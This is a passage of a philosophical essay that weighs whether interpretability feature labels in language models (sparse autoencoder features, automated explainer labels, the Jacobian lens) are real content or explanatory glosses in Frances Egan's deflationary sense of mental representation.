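# Are interpretability feature labels real content or explanatory gloss?

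## What a feature label is and how it gets written

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the inner workings of trained neural networks to explain their outputs. The kind of network behind a chatbot turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, into a prediction of the next word. Researchers search these numbers for patterns they can treat as single variables. They call such a pattern a feature and usually give it a short name in ordinary language, called a feature label. The best-known label comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet that grew strong when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

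The pattern may really be about the bridge, and would be even if no researcher had ever looked. Or it may be a quantity that rises and falls with the input, which people call "Golden Gate Bridge" because the description helps them. The philosopher Frances Egan takes the second view of the meanings that cognitive scientists assign to internal states, and calls these added descriptions glosses. Whether the same is true of neural networks depends partly on what the labels attach to and on how people, and lately other models, write them.

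### Activations, vehicles and contents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector encodes little more than the token's identity at the first layer. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns it into a score for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers study the vector's values in between, which are called activations.

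A vector with a thousand entries is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and directions in that space may be meaningful units. Templeton and colleagues rely on the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions and that a network fits in more of these directions than its space has dimensions. The second is possible if the directions are only nearly at right angles to one another. If both hypotheses are true, single neurons are poor units of study, because each neuron takes part in many directions at once. The paper's data fit this. For 82% of a random sample of features, even the best-matching neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature.

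Philosophers of mind distinguish between a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that has causal effects, and its content, which is what that state is about. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. Content sets a standard of correctness, and without it a direction with a value is neither right nor wrong. For example, the bridge feature's activity on a passage about a San Francisco landmark other than the Golden Gate Bridge is a small mistake if the feature is about that bridge, but accurate if it is about San Francisco landmarks in general.

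Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. In the same paper, they described neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads", which are things in pictures. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they sometimes called a feature a direction.

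Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the Golden Gate Bridge itself as an example of a "feature" in the sense of content. They argue that using the same word for content and vehicle blurs two questions: what a model represents (the content), and which part of the model represents it (the vehicle). The announcement "we found the Golden Gate Bridge feature" seems to answer both, so people can easily mistake good evidence about the vehicle for evidence about the content. In strict usage, "feature" means the vehicle, and the feature label is the phrase people use to state its content.

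### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

The bridge feature is a unit in a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues took activation vectors from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and trained autoencoders to reproduce them. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, computes a value for every feature. For feature *i* and activation vector *x* the value is

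$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of *w* and *x* and adds up the products. The number *b* is a constant offset. ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activity from the feature values:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

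Here *d* is each feature's direction, and the first term is a vector that is the same for every input.

For a two-dimensional example, let x = (3, 4), w = (0.6, 0.8) and the offset b = −1. The products are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. Adding the offset gives 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive, so the feature's value is 4. Now let x = (4, −3), which has the same length but points in a different direction. The products cancel, the offset gives −1, and ReLU turns this into zero, so the feature is inactive. If the feature's decoder direction is also (0.6, 0.8), it contributes 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) to the reconstruction of the first vector. The fixed vector and the other features have to supply the remaining (0.6, 0.8).

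Training adjusts all the weights so as to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\,\Big]$$

The first part measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. Researchers choose λ, the weight of this penalty, and the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was not captured by any feature. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features stayed at zero throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

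These equations map vectors to vectors and contain no labels. The bridge feature's only name from training is 34M/31164353, its place in the largest dictionary. Swapping the labels of two features would not change any feature value or any reply from Claude. A label can still be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from work that somebody does after training.

### Reading passages and proposing a description

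To label a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and collects the passages on which the feature is most active. The researcher then guesses what the passages have in common and tries to disprove the guess.

Templeton and colleagues used further examples to rule out possible labels for a feature that fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a few lines of Python code. The feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English, but did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, so it was not a detector of typing errors. They settled on the label "errors in code", but noted that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind of error.

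Nobody can label millions of features by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) described an automatic method, which the company applied to the individual neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. In *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Atkinson and Feucht call the model being studied the "subject model" and the model that describes its neurons the "explainer". The explainer, here GPT-4, receives tokens from the subject model's input together with a neuron's activations, and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 then uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

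OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and a little over 1,000, about one in 300, reached 0.8. The limitations OpenAI lists are more relevant here than the scores. A neuron might track a single concept for which people have no word, so any short label would be wrong to some degree. The method also considers only the input, so the label "full stops" would predict a neuron's activity well whether the neuron was signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or advancing a count of sentences.

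In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to sparse autoencoders and cut the cost of writing labels to about $200 per million features. They first recorded feature activity over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and gave the marked text to an explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had decided before the explainer saw any feature that each label would be a single short phrase. They told it to write a concise interpretation, let it skip uninformative examples, and forbade it to list several possible interpretations. So if two descriptions fit the passages equally well, the label gives only one, and readers cannot tell that there was another.

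The choice of passages also affects the label's wording. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activity led the explainer to write about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When Paulo and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activity, the label widened to cover zones and cushions, and also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The feature seems to track a string of letters at least as much as an idea. The wide label scored 0.93 and the narrow one 0.74 on detection, a test in which another model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Broad sampling does not always produce the better label. For a different feature, the strongest passages gave a sensible label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the broad sample gave a confused one about prepositions and possession,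 which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

Across a test bed of more than 500 features, the median label scored about 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for a random label. Labels therefore carry information about when features fire, although the typical label is well short of perfect. The same label can also score very differently on different tests. A label describing web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing, a test in which the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. It scored 0.19 on OpenAI's older test of predicting activity token by token, because the scoring model could not predict which parts of an address would activate the feature.

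All of these tests concern a feature's inputs. Paulo and colleagues also found a feature with no simple description in terms of inputs, whose activation made the model produce words related to reputation. For features like that, they let the explainer describe the effect on the output and scored the description by how well it could be identified from the altered text. On average, features with poor input-based labels did slightly better on this test. The choice between inputs and outputs can therefore also determine whether a feature gets a usable label at all.

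### Labelling since 2025

More recent work changes who writes the label, what form it takes and how much it is tested. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that free-prose descriptions can be vague and inconsistent, and replaces them with expressions in a small structured language. These expressions were as accurate as ordinary prose, but shorter and more uniform, and in user studies they helped people build accurate mental models of the features. The user studies measured the labels' effect on readers, and a well-made gloss would also do well on that measure.

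In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automate something close to the hand-testing of the code-error feature. Their agent proposes competing descriptions, tests them on controlled prompts and revises them. Its labels are better than those an explainer writes in a single pass. This method restores some of the comparison between hypotheses that the 2024 instructions had suppressed.

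Another approach is to have the model explain itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can learn to describe their own internals from tens of thousands of example explanations, and that they generalize to new queries. A model generally explained itself better than a different model with the same training could, even when the other model was considerably more capable. The paper attributes part of the gain to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal states in a way that an outsider can't. If that's right, some of a label's content comes from the network itself. But the model still learns from the training examples what an explanation should look like, so a self-written label also reflects the conventions of the people who wrote or selected those examples.

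The largest departure came in July 2026, from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce what they call the Jacobian lens, which describes an activation by the words it disposes the model to say. They take the vector *h* at layer ℓ and ask how a tiny change in it would shift the final-layer vector, at the same token and at all later ones. They average the answer over positions and over a thousand prompts. The result is one matrix per layer:

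$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top few tokens serve as the description. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appears in the prompt or the reply.

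Each lens vector corresponds to one token by construction, so the method itself supplies a word, and nobody has to read passages and propose a phrase as with the sparse autoencoder. However, most of the model's features lie outside the set that the lens picks out, and the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The basic version also handles only single tokens, which makes a name like "Golden Gate Bridge" awkward to represent. The words it does produce still need interpretation. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers took as the model's recognition that it was being evaluated. That interpretation may well be correct, and the paper supports it with interventions, but it goes beyond the two words the lens produced.

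### The Golden Gate Bridge feature in full

Despite these newer methods, the bridge feature is still the example most people have in mind, and its label did well on most of the checks Templeton and colleagues ran. Essentially all of the feature's strongest activations fell on references to the bridge. The researchers also took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. A label like "the words Golden Gate Bridge" would therefore be too narrow.

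The researchers wrote a four-point scale to measure what they call specificity, which is whether the bridge is reliably present when the feature is active. A label scored 0 if it was irrelevant to the passage, 1 if it was only vaguely related or related to text some way off, 2 if it loosely fit the marked text or was connected to something near it, and 3 if it cleanly matched the marked text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model of the same family, graded about 1,000 activations, and the researchers checked some of its grades by hand. Strong activations were rated highly consistent with the label.

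Weak activations fit the label less well. The feature responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons and do not choose between them. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature might respond most to central cases and a little to related ones. The autoencoder might have separated the features badly, or neighbouring directions might interfere with each other. Or the label might be slightly wrong. On some of these explanations the weak activity is noise around a correct label, but on the last it is evidence against the label.

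*Scaling Monosemanticity* plays down the poor fit between labels and weaker activations, arguing that very weak activity probably means little and that the strongest activations affect the model most. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the paper, argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both positions can be right if strong activations are a small share of the total. The label would then describe the feature well when it affects the model most, but badly most of the time it is active. That is good enough for steering the model, but anyone using the label to infer what the model is processing at a given moment would have to be more careful.

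The reverse check is whether the feature fires whenever the bridge comes up. The researchers call this sensitivity and say they had difficulty measuring it rigorously, so the Wikipedia sentences are only a basic check. They also chose the bridge feature and three others because these were easy to interpret, and they warn that the four do not represent the dictionary as a whole. One of the others, from the smallest dictionary, is labeled "monuments and popular tourist attractions" and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

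Templeton and colleagues also tested their labels by steering, which means changing a feature's value while the network runs and observing the effect on its output. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held a transit-infrastructure feature at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They count this as compelling evidence for their labels, with some justification. They had written the labels solely from passages in which the features were active, and they intervened in contexts where the features were inactive, so the steering result was a prediction that could have failed. But ten times the maximum is far outside anything the network produces when it reads ordinary text, and an effect at that level is indirect evidence about what the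 feature does at its normal values.

Anthropic briefly let the public try the steered model, and its post *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the replies began to focus on the bridge whatever the question was. Willison, in his own note titled *Golden Gate Claude*, describes asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it described as fitting for a bird with a "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". This is some evidence that the feature influences more than the model's use of the bridge's name, because raising one number also brought in what the model had learned about the bridge's colour and cables.

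## Egan's account of mental representation

Neuroscientists routinely write that a group of brain cells represents an edge, a place or the position of a hand. Egan takes the cells and their activity to be real, but thinks that scientists choose the description "edge" partly because it suits what they want to explain. She calls this a deflationary account of mental representation, one that is realist about vehicles (the cells and their activity) and pragmatic about content (what they are said to represent). *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the account to perception and to everyday talk about beliefs, but its core is about theories that treat the brain as a computer. Her simplest example is a machine that adds.

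### Two mappings for an adding machine

An adding machine contains voltages or gear positions, and no numbers. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, describes it with two mappings. The realization function groups the machine's physical states by the part they play in its workings. Suppose the machine stores numbers as voltages and behaves in exactly the same way at 1.97 volts as at 2.04. The realization function then treats both voltages as one state, *s*₁. These groups are the vehicles. The interpretation function pairs each vehicle with a number. The machine computes addition if the following holds whenever *s*₁ and *s*₂ together cause *s*₃:

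$$f_I(s_3) = f_I(s_1) + f_I(s_2)$$

If *s*₁ maps to 2 and *s*₂ to 3, the machine has to move into a state that maps to 5.

The numbers cause nothing, and the machine would run the same way if nobody had written down the interpretation function. But the function still has to fit the machine. If *s*₃ mapped to 6, the equation would be false. A mapping that works therefore captures something real about which states cause which, although others may work too (doubling every number leaves the equation true).

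Egan compares vehicles to genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore many of their other chemical differences, but nobody concludes from this that genes are unreal. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* quotes the claim in Egan's book that computational structures are "as real as written texts, maps and so on".

The numbers are what Egan calls mathematical content. A system's inputs represent the arguments of the function it computes, and its outputs represent the values. Her view of this content has become more modest over time. Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, held that computational states have their mathematical content essentially, so that a state with different mathematical content would be a different kind of state. In a more recent reply to a critic, *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*,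 she calls it "a trivial consequence" of describing a system as computing a function. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reasonably questions whether anything so thin should be called content. The thinness does help Egan in one way, because if a theory of the brain depended on cells standing for numbers, someone would have to explain how they do so.

Egan also makes vehicles a condition for having any representations ("no vehicles, no representations"). Bayesian theories of perception describe the brain as estimating shapes and distances from uncertain evidence, and Michael Rescorla objects to Egan that these theories define mental states by what they represent. Egan replies that the theories do not yet specify any internal structures or the causal processes that act on them. She thinks that until they do, nobody can tell whether the contents belong to the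 theory or only to its presentation.

### Marr's theory of edge detection

Egan's favourite real example is David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. The eye receives a pattern of light, but a person sees objects with boundaries, and Marr wanted to explain how the visual system gets from one to the other. An early step in his theory is a filter that computes

$$R = \nabla^2 (G * I)$$

*I* is the light intensity at each point of the retinal image. *G* is a bell-shaped set of weights, and the star means replacing each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it, which blurs away noise. The remaining symbol, the Laplacian, measures how fast the slope of the intensity is changing.

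Leaving out the blurring, we can show what the filter does on a single row of points with intensities 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30, 30. For each point that has two neighbours, the filter adds the neighbours' intensities and subtracts twice the point's own. The results are 0, 10, 0, −10, 0. They change from positive to negative at the middle of the rise, where the image goes from dark to light. In Marr's theory, the visual system detects these changes of sign, or zero-crossings, because they mark sharp changes in intensity.

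The calculation is defined without reference to edges, or even light. Egan points out that the same filter would compute the same function in an auditory system or in a brain in a vat. She makes the same point about Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup is at (5, 5), the hand has to move by (3, 4). A sailor who knows the distance and direction from his home port to both his ship and a buried treasure can plot his course to the treasure with the same subtraction.

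Computing this function helps people see because of what the world is like. On Earth, when sharp changes in intensity occur together at several scales, there is usually something physical at that spot, either the boundary of an object or a change in how the surface reflects light or how much light falls on it. Egan calls general facts of this kind the ecological component of the theory. They include reliable correlations between an organism's internal states and conditions in its normal environment.

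What Egan calls the theory proper includes the ecological component, the function, the algorithm that computes it, the structures the algorithm works on, and the processes that use them. Marr also named one of these structures EDGE and described it as representing edges. Egan treats that description as a gloss. The theory proper already covers what the filter computes, the correlation between its results and physical boundaries on Earth, and how later processes use those results. She argues that this is enough to explain why people generally succeed in seeing what is where, and why they sometimes fail, without adding that the structure represents an edge.

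### Correlations with the world are part of the theory

Critics often overlook the ecological component of Egan's account. For Egan, it is an ordinary scientific fact that a structure in the visual system reliably appears when there is a boundary in front of the eyes, and this would be true even if nobody had ever called the structure a representation. Critics who overlook this component take her to hold that the theory proper is pure mathematics and that the gloss supplies every connection with the outside world. Mace and Roskies, for example, summarize her view in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* as the claim that the gloss is needed to relate computational states to the world.

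William Bechtel argues against Egan that content can't be a mere gloss. His example is place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. He says the purpose of research on these cells is to find out what they represent. Egan agrees with nearly everything he reports, but she says the achievement was to discover which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing goes on to guide the rat's behaviour. Once researchers know this, she argues, saying that a cell represents a location is a convenience.

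Showing that a state tracks something in the world, and that the organism uses it, does not refute the deflationary account, because the dispute is over whether there is a further fact about when the state is correct. If a place cell for the north corner fires while the rat is in the south corner, the correlation between the cell's firing and the north corner is slightly weaker. If the cell represents the north corner, the firing is also an error. Egan's opponents think this error is a fact about the rat, while Egan thinks it exists only relative to a gloss.

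### The argument from indeterminacy

Egan's case for this can be set out in five steps:

1. A state with content is accurate under some conditions and not others, so its content has to be definite enough to settle when the state is mistaken.
2. Causal, teleological and similarity relations between a state and the world each fit several contents equally well.
3. Scientists assign definite contents all the same.
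4. What they want to explain, together with the language they write in, accounts for their choice.
5. The theory proper explains the organism's successes and failures without these contents.

Egan concludes that the contents belong to the gloss. She calls them cognitive content, meaning content about things in the world, such as edges or flies, rather than about numbers.

Most of the philosophical argument is about the three kinds of relation. On a causal theory, an internal state means *cat* because cats cause it. But a cat causes the state by first causing a cat-like pattern on the retina, so the pattern is as good a candidate for the content as the cat. A large rat on a dark night may cause the state too, and the theory has to count this as an error rather than as part of what the state means. Philosophers have added conditions to deal with such cases. Fred Dretske required that only cats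 cause the state during an initial period of learning. Jerry Fodor required that the rat's power to cause the state depend on the cat's, and not the other way round. Egan finds Fodor's final set of conditions unintuitive and argues that it still does not single out one content.

According to teleological theories, a state means *cat* if its biological function is to indicate cats. Egan's example is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, usually flies. Supporters of these theories have proposed at different times that the state behind the tongue-flick represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. All three proposals fit the frog's evolutionary history, since a state that responded to any of these things would have fed the frog. Following W. V. O. Quine, Egan adds that a detector of undetached fly parts would have fed the frog just as well.

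A similarity theory treats an internal state like a map, which represents a town because its layout matches the town's. But resemblance is symmetric, and the town does not represent the map, so the theory has to add something about use. The larger difficulty is that any structure matches a great many things in the world.

None of this stops scientists, because they already have something to explain when they study the frog. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader asked how scientists select the relevant correlations without already interpreting the internal states. Egan used the frog as an example and matched each of the three contents to an explanatory aim. The table also shows what follows from each choice when the frog snaps at an edible beetle or a lead pellet.

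| What the scientist wants to explain | Content | Snap at a beetle | Snap at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog's role in its ecological niche | fly | mistake | mistake |
| How the process helps the frog survive | frog food | accurate | mistake |
| How the prey-catching mechanism works | small dark moving thing | accurate | accurate |

The frog's behavior and the states of its nervous system are the same in every row, and only the verdicts differ. Scientists write in ordinary language, which divides the world into flies, so nobody writes about Quine's candidates, such as undetached fly parts.

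Egan limits which contents a scientist can assign to a brain state. A scientist could interpret a state as representing stock prices only if it tracked the market, which would require a causal connection between the two. The organism must also use the state in a way that helps with the task in question. These requirements rule out most contents, and scientists choose among the rest according to their explanatory aims.

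Orlandi identifies a gap in the argument. Nobody can say exactly what a toad's neurons represent (toads raise the same puzzle as frogs), but it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on anyone's interests. The neurons might have a real content that is less precise than any of the English phrases. Egan's survey also covers only the theories philosophers have proposed so far. She allows that someone could find a relation that picks out a single content, but expects it to be too complicated to help anyone understand meaning.

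Both points weaken the argument if it rests on indeterminacy alone. But Egan excludes cognitive content from the theory proper because she claims the theory explains everything without it, and that claim could be true even if every state had one definite content. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, rejects Egan's low estimate of cognitive content partly because he thinks we need to understand how the two kinds of content are related in order to understand how a perceiver relates to the environment. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory bases content on the correlations and structural correspondences that figure in causal explanations. Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that this theory also needs pragmatic considerations to arrive at definite contents. Shea replies that representation is no more relative to our interests than the properties found in any other science.

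### What a gloss is for

Although the theory proper is supposed to be sufficient on its own, Egan does not recommend dropping talk of content, because she thinks it is useful in several ways.

For Egan, the main purpose of content is to connect a theory with the ability it is meant to explain. Vision scientists begin with a question about seeing and end with a theory about filters, zero-crossings and correlations. A reader can follow the theory and still wonder what it has to do with seeing. Describing the theory's structures as representations of light intensities, then of edges, then of surfaces, shows the connection. Egan calls content "connective tissue" between the mathematical processes and the familiar ability.

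Content also helps scientists and students keep track of what happens inside a system, and they can choose whichever description is easiest to use at a given stage. The causes of Marr's EDGE structure include changes in depth, surface orientation, lighting and reflectance. A scientist who finds this list unwieldy can say instead that the zero-crossings represent discontinuities in the image. Egan treats these choices as expository and accepts that they may simplify a good deal.

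Early in a research project, content can stand in for a theory that does not exist yet. Before anyone knows which function the visual system computes, a scientist can suppose that something in it represents edges and look for it. Egan concedes that "gloss" is not quite the right word at this stage, when there is little or no theory to gloss. The concession matters because it means that talk of content sometimes comes before the theory and guides its construction. Mace and Roskies base an objection on this, arguing that neuroscientists cannot identify vehicles without first assigning content. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan grants that the search requires an "experimental variable", such as some aspect of the stimulus or of behaviour.

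Finally, a gloss sorts what a mechanism does into accurate runs and mistakes. In poor light, a shadow may produce the structure that an object's boundary normally produces. If the structure represents edges, the visual system has mistaken a shadow for an edge. Yet the filter has computed the same function as always, and has computed it correctly. What has failed is the task of seeing what is where, and it was people who picked out that task as the thing to explain. Egan concludes that a mechanism can misrepresent only relative to such a task. (A filter that broke down and computed the wrong value would be a different case, an error about its mathematical content.)

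In the same paper, Egan uses a thought experiment to explore how far the choice of gloss depends on its audience. She imagines a visual mechanism called Visua whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physically identical mechanism correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there to see what is around them. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" is right for both, so the author invents the word "edgedow" to cover the two. The new edition is accurate but sells badly on Earth, because readers need an appendix to translate edgedows back into edges. The mechanism and the theory proper's account of its computation are the same in both editions, but "edge" is the better word on Earth because people there are asking about edges.

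A defender of real content can reply that the two mechanisms stand in different relations to their surroundings, and that this difference is a fact about the planets that doesn't depend on which textbooks anyone buys. Egan would accept these relations but assign them to the ecological component. The example shows that more than one description can be true to those facts, but it doesn't show that each mechanism lacks a content of its own.

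### Neither fiction nor interpretation

Egan rejects fictionalism about mental representation, though "gloss" can easily be mistaken for "fiction". Fictionalists think that scientists talk as if there were representations in the brain because the story is useful, much as a teacher might describe subatomic particles as tiny planets. Egan objects that fictional objects cannot cause anything, whereas representations, meaning the vehicles, cause behaviour all the time.

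Egan also takes the mathematical description of these vehicles literally. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff has argued that computational models idealize too much to be literally true of brains, whose activity is noisy. She replies that an idealized description can still be approximately true. Every physical device is noisy, so if Kirchhoff's reasoning were sound, laptops wouldn't compute either.

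Daniel Dennett's interpretivism is closer to Egan's view, but she distances herself from it too. Dennett holds, roughly, that to have a belief is to behave in ways that an observer can reliably predict by attributing the belief. On Egan's account, the vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them, and only their contents depend on interpretation.

Noam Chomsky agrees with Egan that cognitive content has no place in the scientific theory itself. But Egan holds that the theory treats internal structures as representing mathematical objects, while Chomsky denies that it treats them as representing anything. He thinks that when a vision scientist mentions a "representation of" a cube, the phrase is a convenient way to classify internal structures and does not relate them to any cube. Egan accepts that such phrases belong to the informal presentation of the theory, but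 thinks Chomsky misses the purpose of that presentation, which is to show how the theory explains the abilities people ask about, such as seeing objects and understanding speech.

Philosophers dispute whether this middle position is stable. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, examines three versions of deflationism and argues that each either misdescribes scientific practice or turns into plain realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations.

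Many philosophers want a naturalistic theory of the mind, one that explains meaning without assuming it. A theory that appealed to scientists' interests to settle what brain states mean would seem to fail that test, since interests are themselves states with meaning. Egan's defence depends on the pragmatic elements being "quarantined" in the gloss, a word she takes from Mark Sprevak. The theory proper contains functions, structures, causes and correlations, all of which a naturalist can accept. In a passage of the book that Mace and Roskies quote, she writes that a computational theory "incurs no explanatory debt" by using pragmatic content.

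Egan can't keep content entirely separate from the theory proper, because scientists choose what to explain before they have a theory, and they describe it in terms of seeing, grasping or knowing where something is. When a reader of her précis pressed this point, Egan accepted that the starting point is described this way but denied that the description carries over to the explanation. That seems right. A chemist may study a substance because it tastes sweet and still explain the taste without supposing that its molecules are sweet. But her reply leaves open whether scientists' interests also affect which correlations and structures they put into the theory proper.

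### The comparison with measuring temperature

Egan's book compares the relation between a state and its content to measurement. When we say that an object has a temperature of 20°C, we locate one of its physical properties on a numerical scale. The property is real and the statement can be false, but the object doesn't contain the number 20. Orlandi quotes Egan's comment that we use the real numbers to gloss temperature without assuming that temperature has all the properties that numbers have. Egan says the same of belief. When we say "Ana believes that it is raining", we use a piece of English to pick out a complex of causes in Ana that helps to explain why she takes an umbrella, but her brain need not contain anything like an English sentence.

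The comparison also shows how one state could have different contents, since the same temperature is 100 on the Celsius scale and 212 on the Fahrenheit scale. Egan applies this to Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth has thoughts about water, and a physically identical twin on the other planet has thoughts about the other liquid, "twater". In a passage that *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) reproduces, she proposes that the two contents pick out the same underlying state in the twins, as the two numbers pick out the same temperature.

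The review objects that 212 and 100 stand for one property, the boiling point of water, whereas "water" and "twater" refer to two different substances. The frog is a simpler example of the same problem. Its snap at a lead pellet is a mistake if the content is "fly" but accurate if the content is "small dark moving thing", and no formula converts one description into the other. Any Celsius reading, by contrast, can be converted into Fahrenheit, so the choice of scale never affects whether a correct reading shows that a pan of water is hot enough to boil.

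Egan can reply that a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss, so there is no independent fact on which the two descriptions conflict. But that reply will convince only readers who already accept the deflationary account. The comparison with temperature shows how a description can be useful, constrained by the facts and still partly conventional, but it gives no separate reason to think that content is like that.

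## The case that feature labels are glosses

Egan wrote her account for theories of the brain, and nobody appears to have published a detailed application of it to trained language models, so applying it to feature labels takes some reconstruction. A natural starting point is her remark about connectionist models, which explain mental abilities with networks of simple connected units. She writes that such a model posits representations if it treats patterns of activation in the inner units as causes of the ability and assigns contents to those patterns "in an appropriate gloss". Interpretability researchers seem to do both. They show that features can affect a model's output by steering the model with them, and they give the features labels.

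The remark doesn't settle the matter, because a connectionist model is a scientist's theory of something else, such as how people read words, whereas the researchers want to explain Claude itself. Egan also says that her account has no implications for devices like the Watt governor, which controls a steam engine's speed with spinning arms that rise as the engine speeds up. Philosophers disagree about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. She thinks we learn little from this dispute about representation in cognitive science, where the theorist starts from an ability such as seeing. To extend her account to Claude, we would have to show that a language model has the parts her scheme requires, including an ability for the theorist to explain.

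A few works come close to doing this. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) discuss Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content, but they apply it to models of living organisms and arrive at a modified fictionalism. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) write about deep learning in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, but they deny that networks encode representations of external things, whereas Egan accepts the representations and deflates only their contents. An informal online article, *What Is a Mental State?*, discusses Egan's view alongside current AI systems. It accepts her realism about vehicles but argues for a less deflationary theory of minds.

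### The parts of the scheme in a language model

The function computed is the easiest part to find. A language model computes a function from the text so far to a score for every possible next token. Researchers studying a single task look at a narrower function. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should score "are" above "is", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. The structures and processes in Egan's theory proper correspond to what interpretability researchers call a circuit, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as the part of a network causally responsible for its behaviour on a task.

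Egan's realization function, which groups physical states by the part they play in a computation, also has a counterpart. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a test for whether a network implements a given algorithm. Call the network *L* and the algorithm *H*. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention *i* that the second map covers, the following has to hold:

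$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same answer as when we make the corresponding change to the algorithm and run that.

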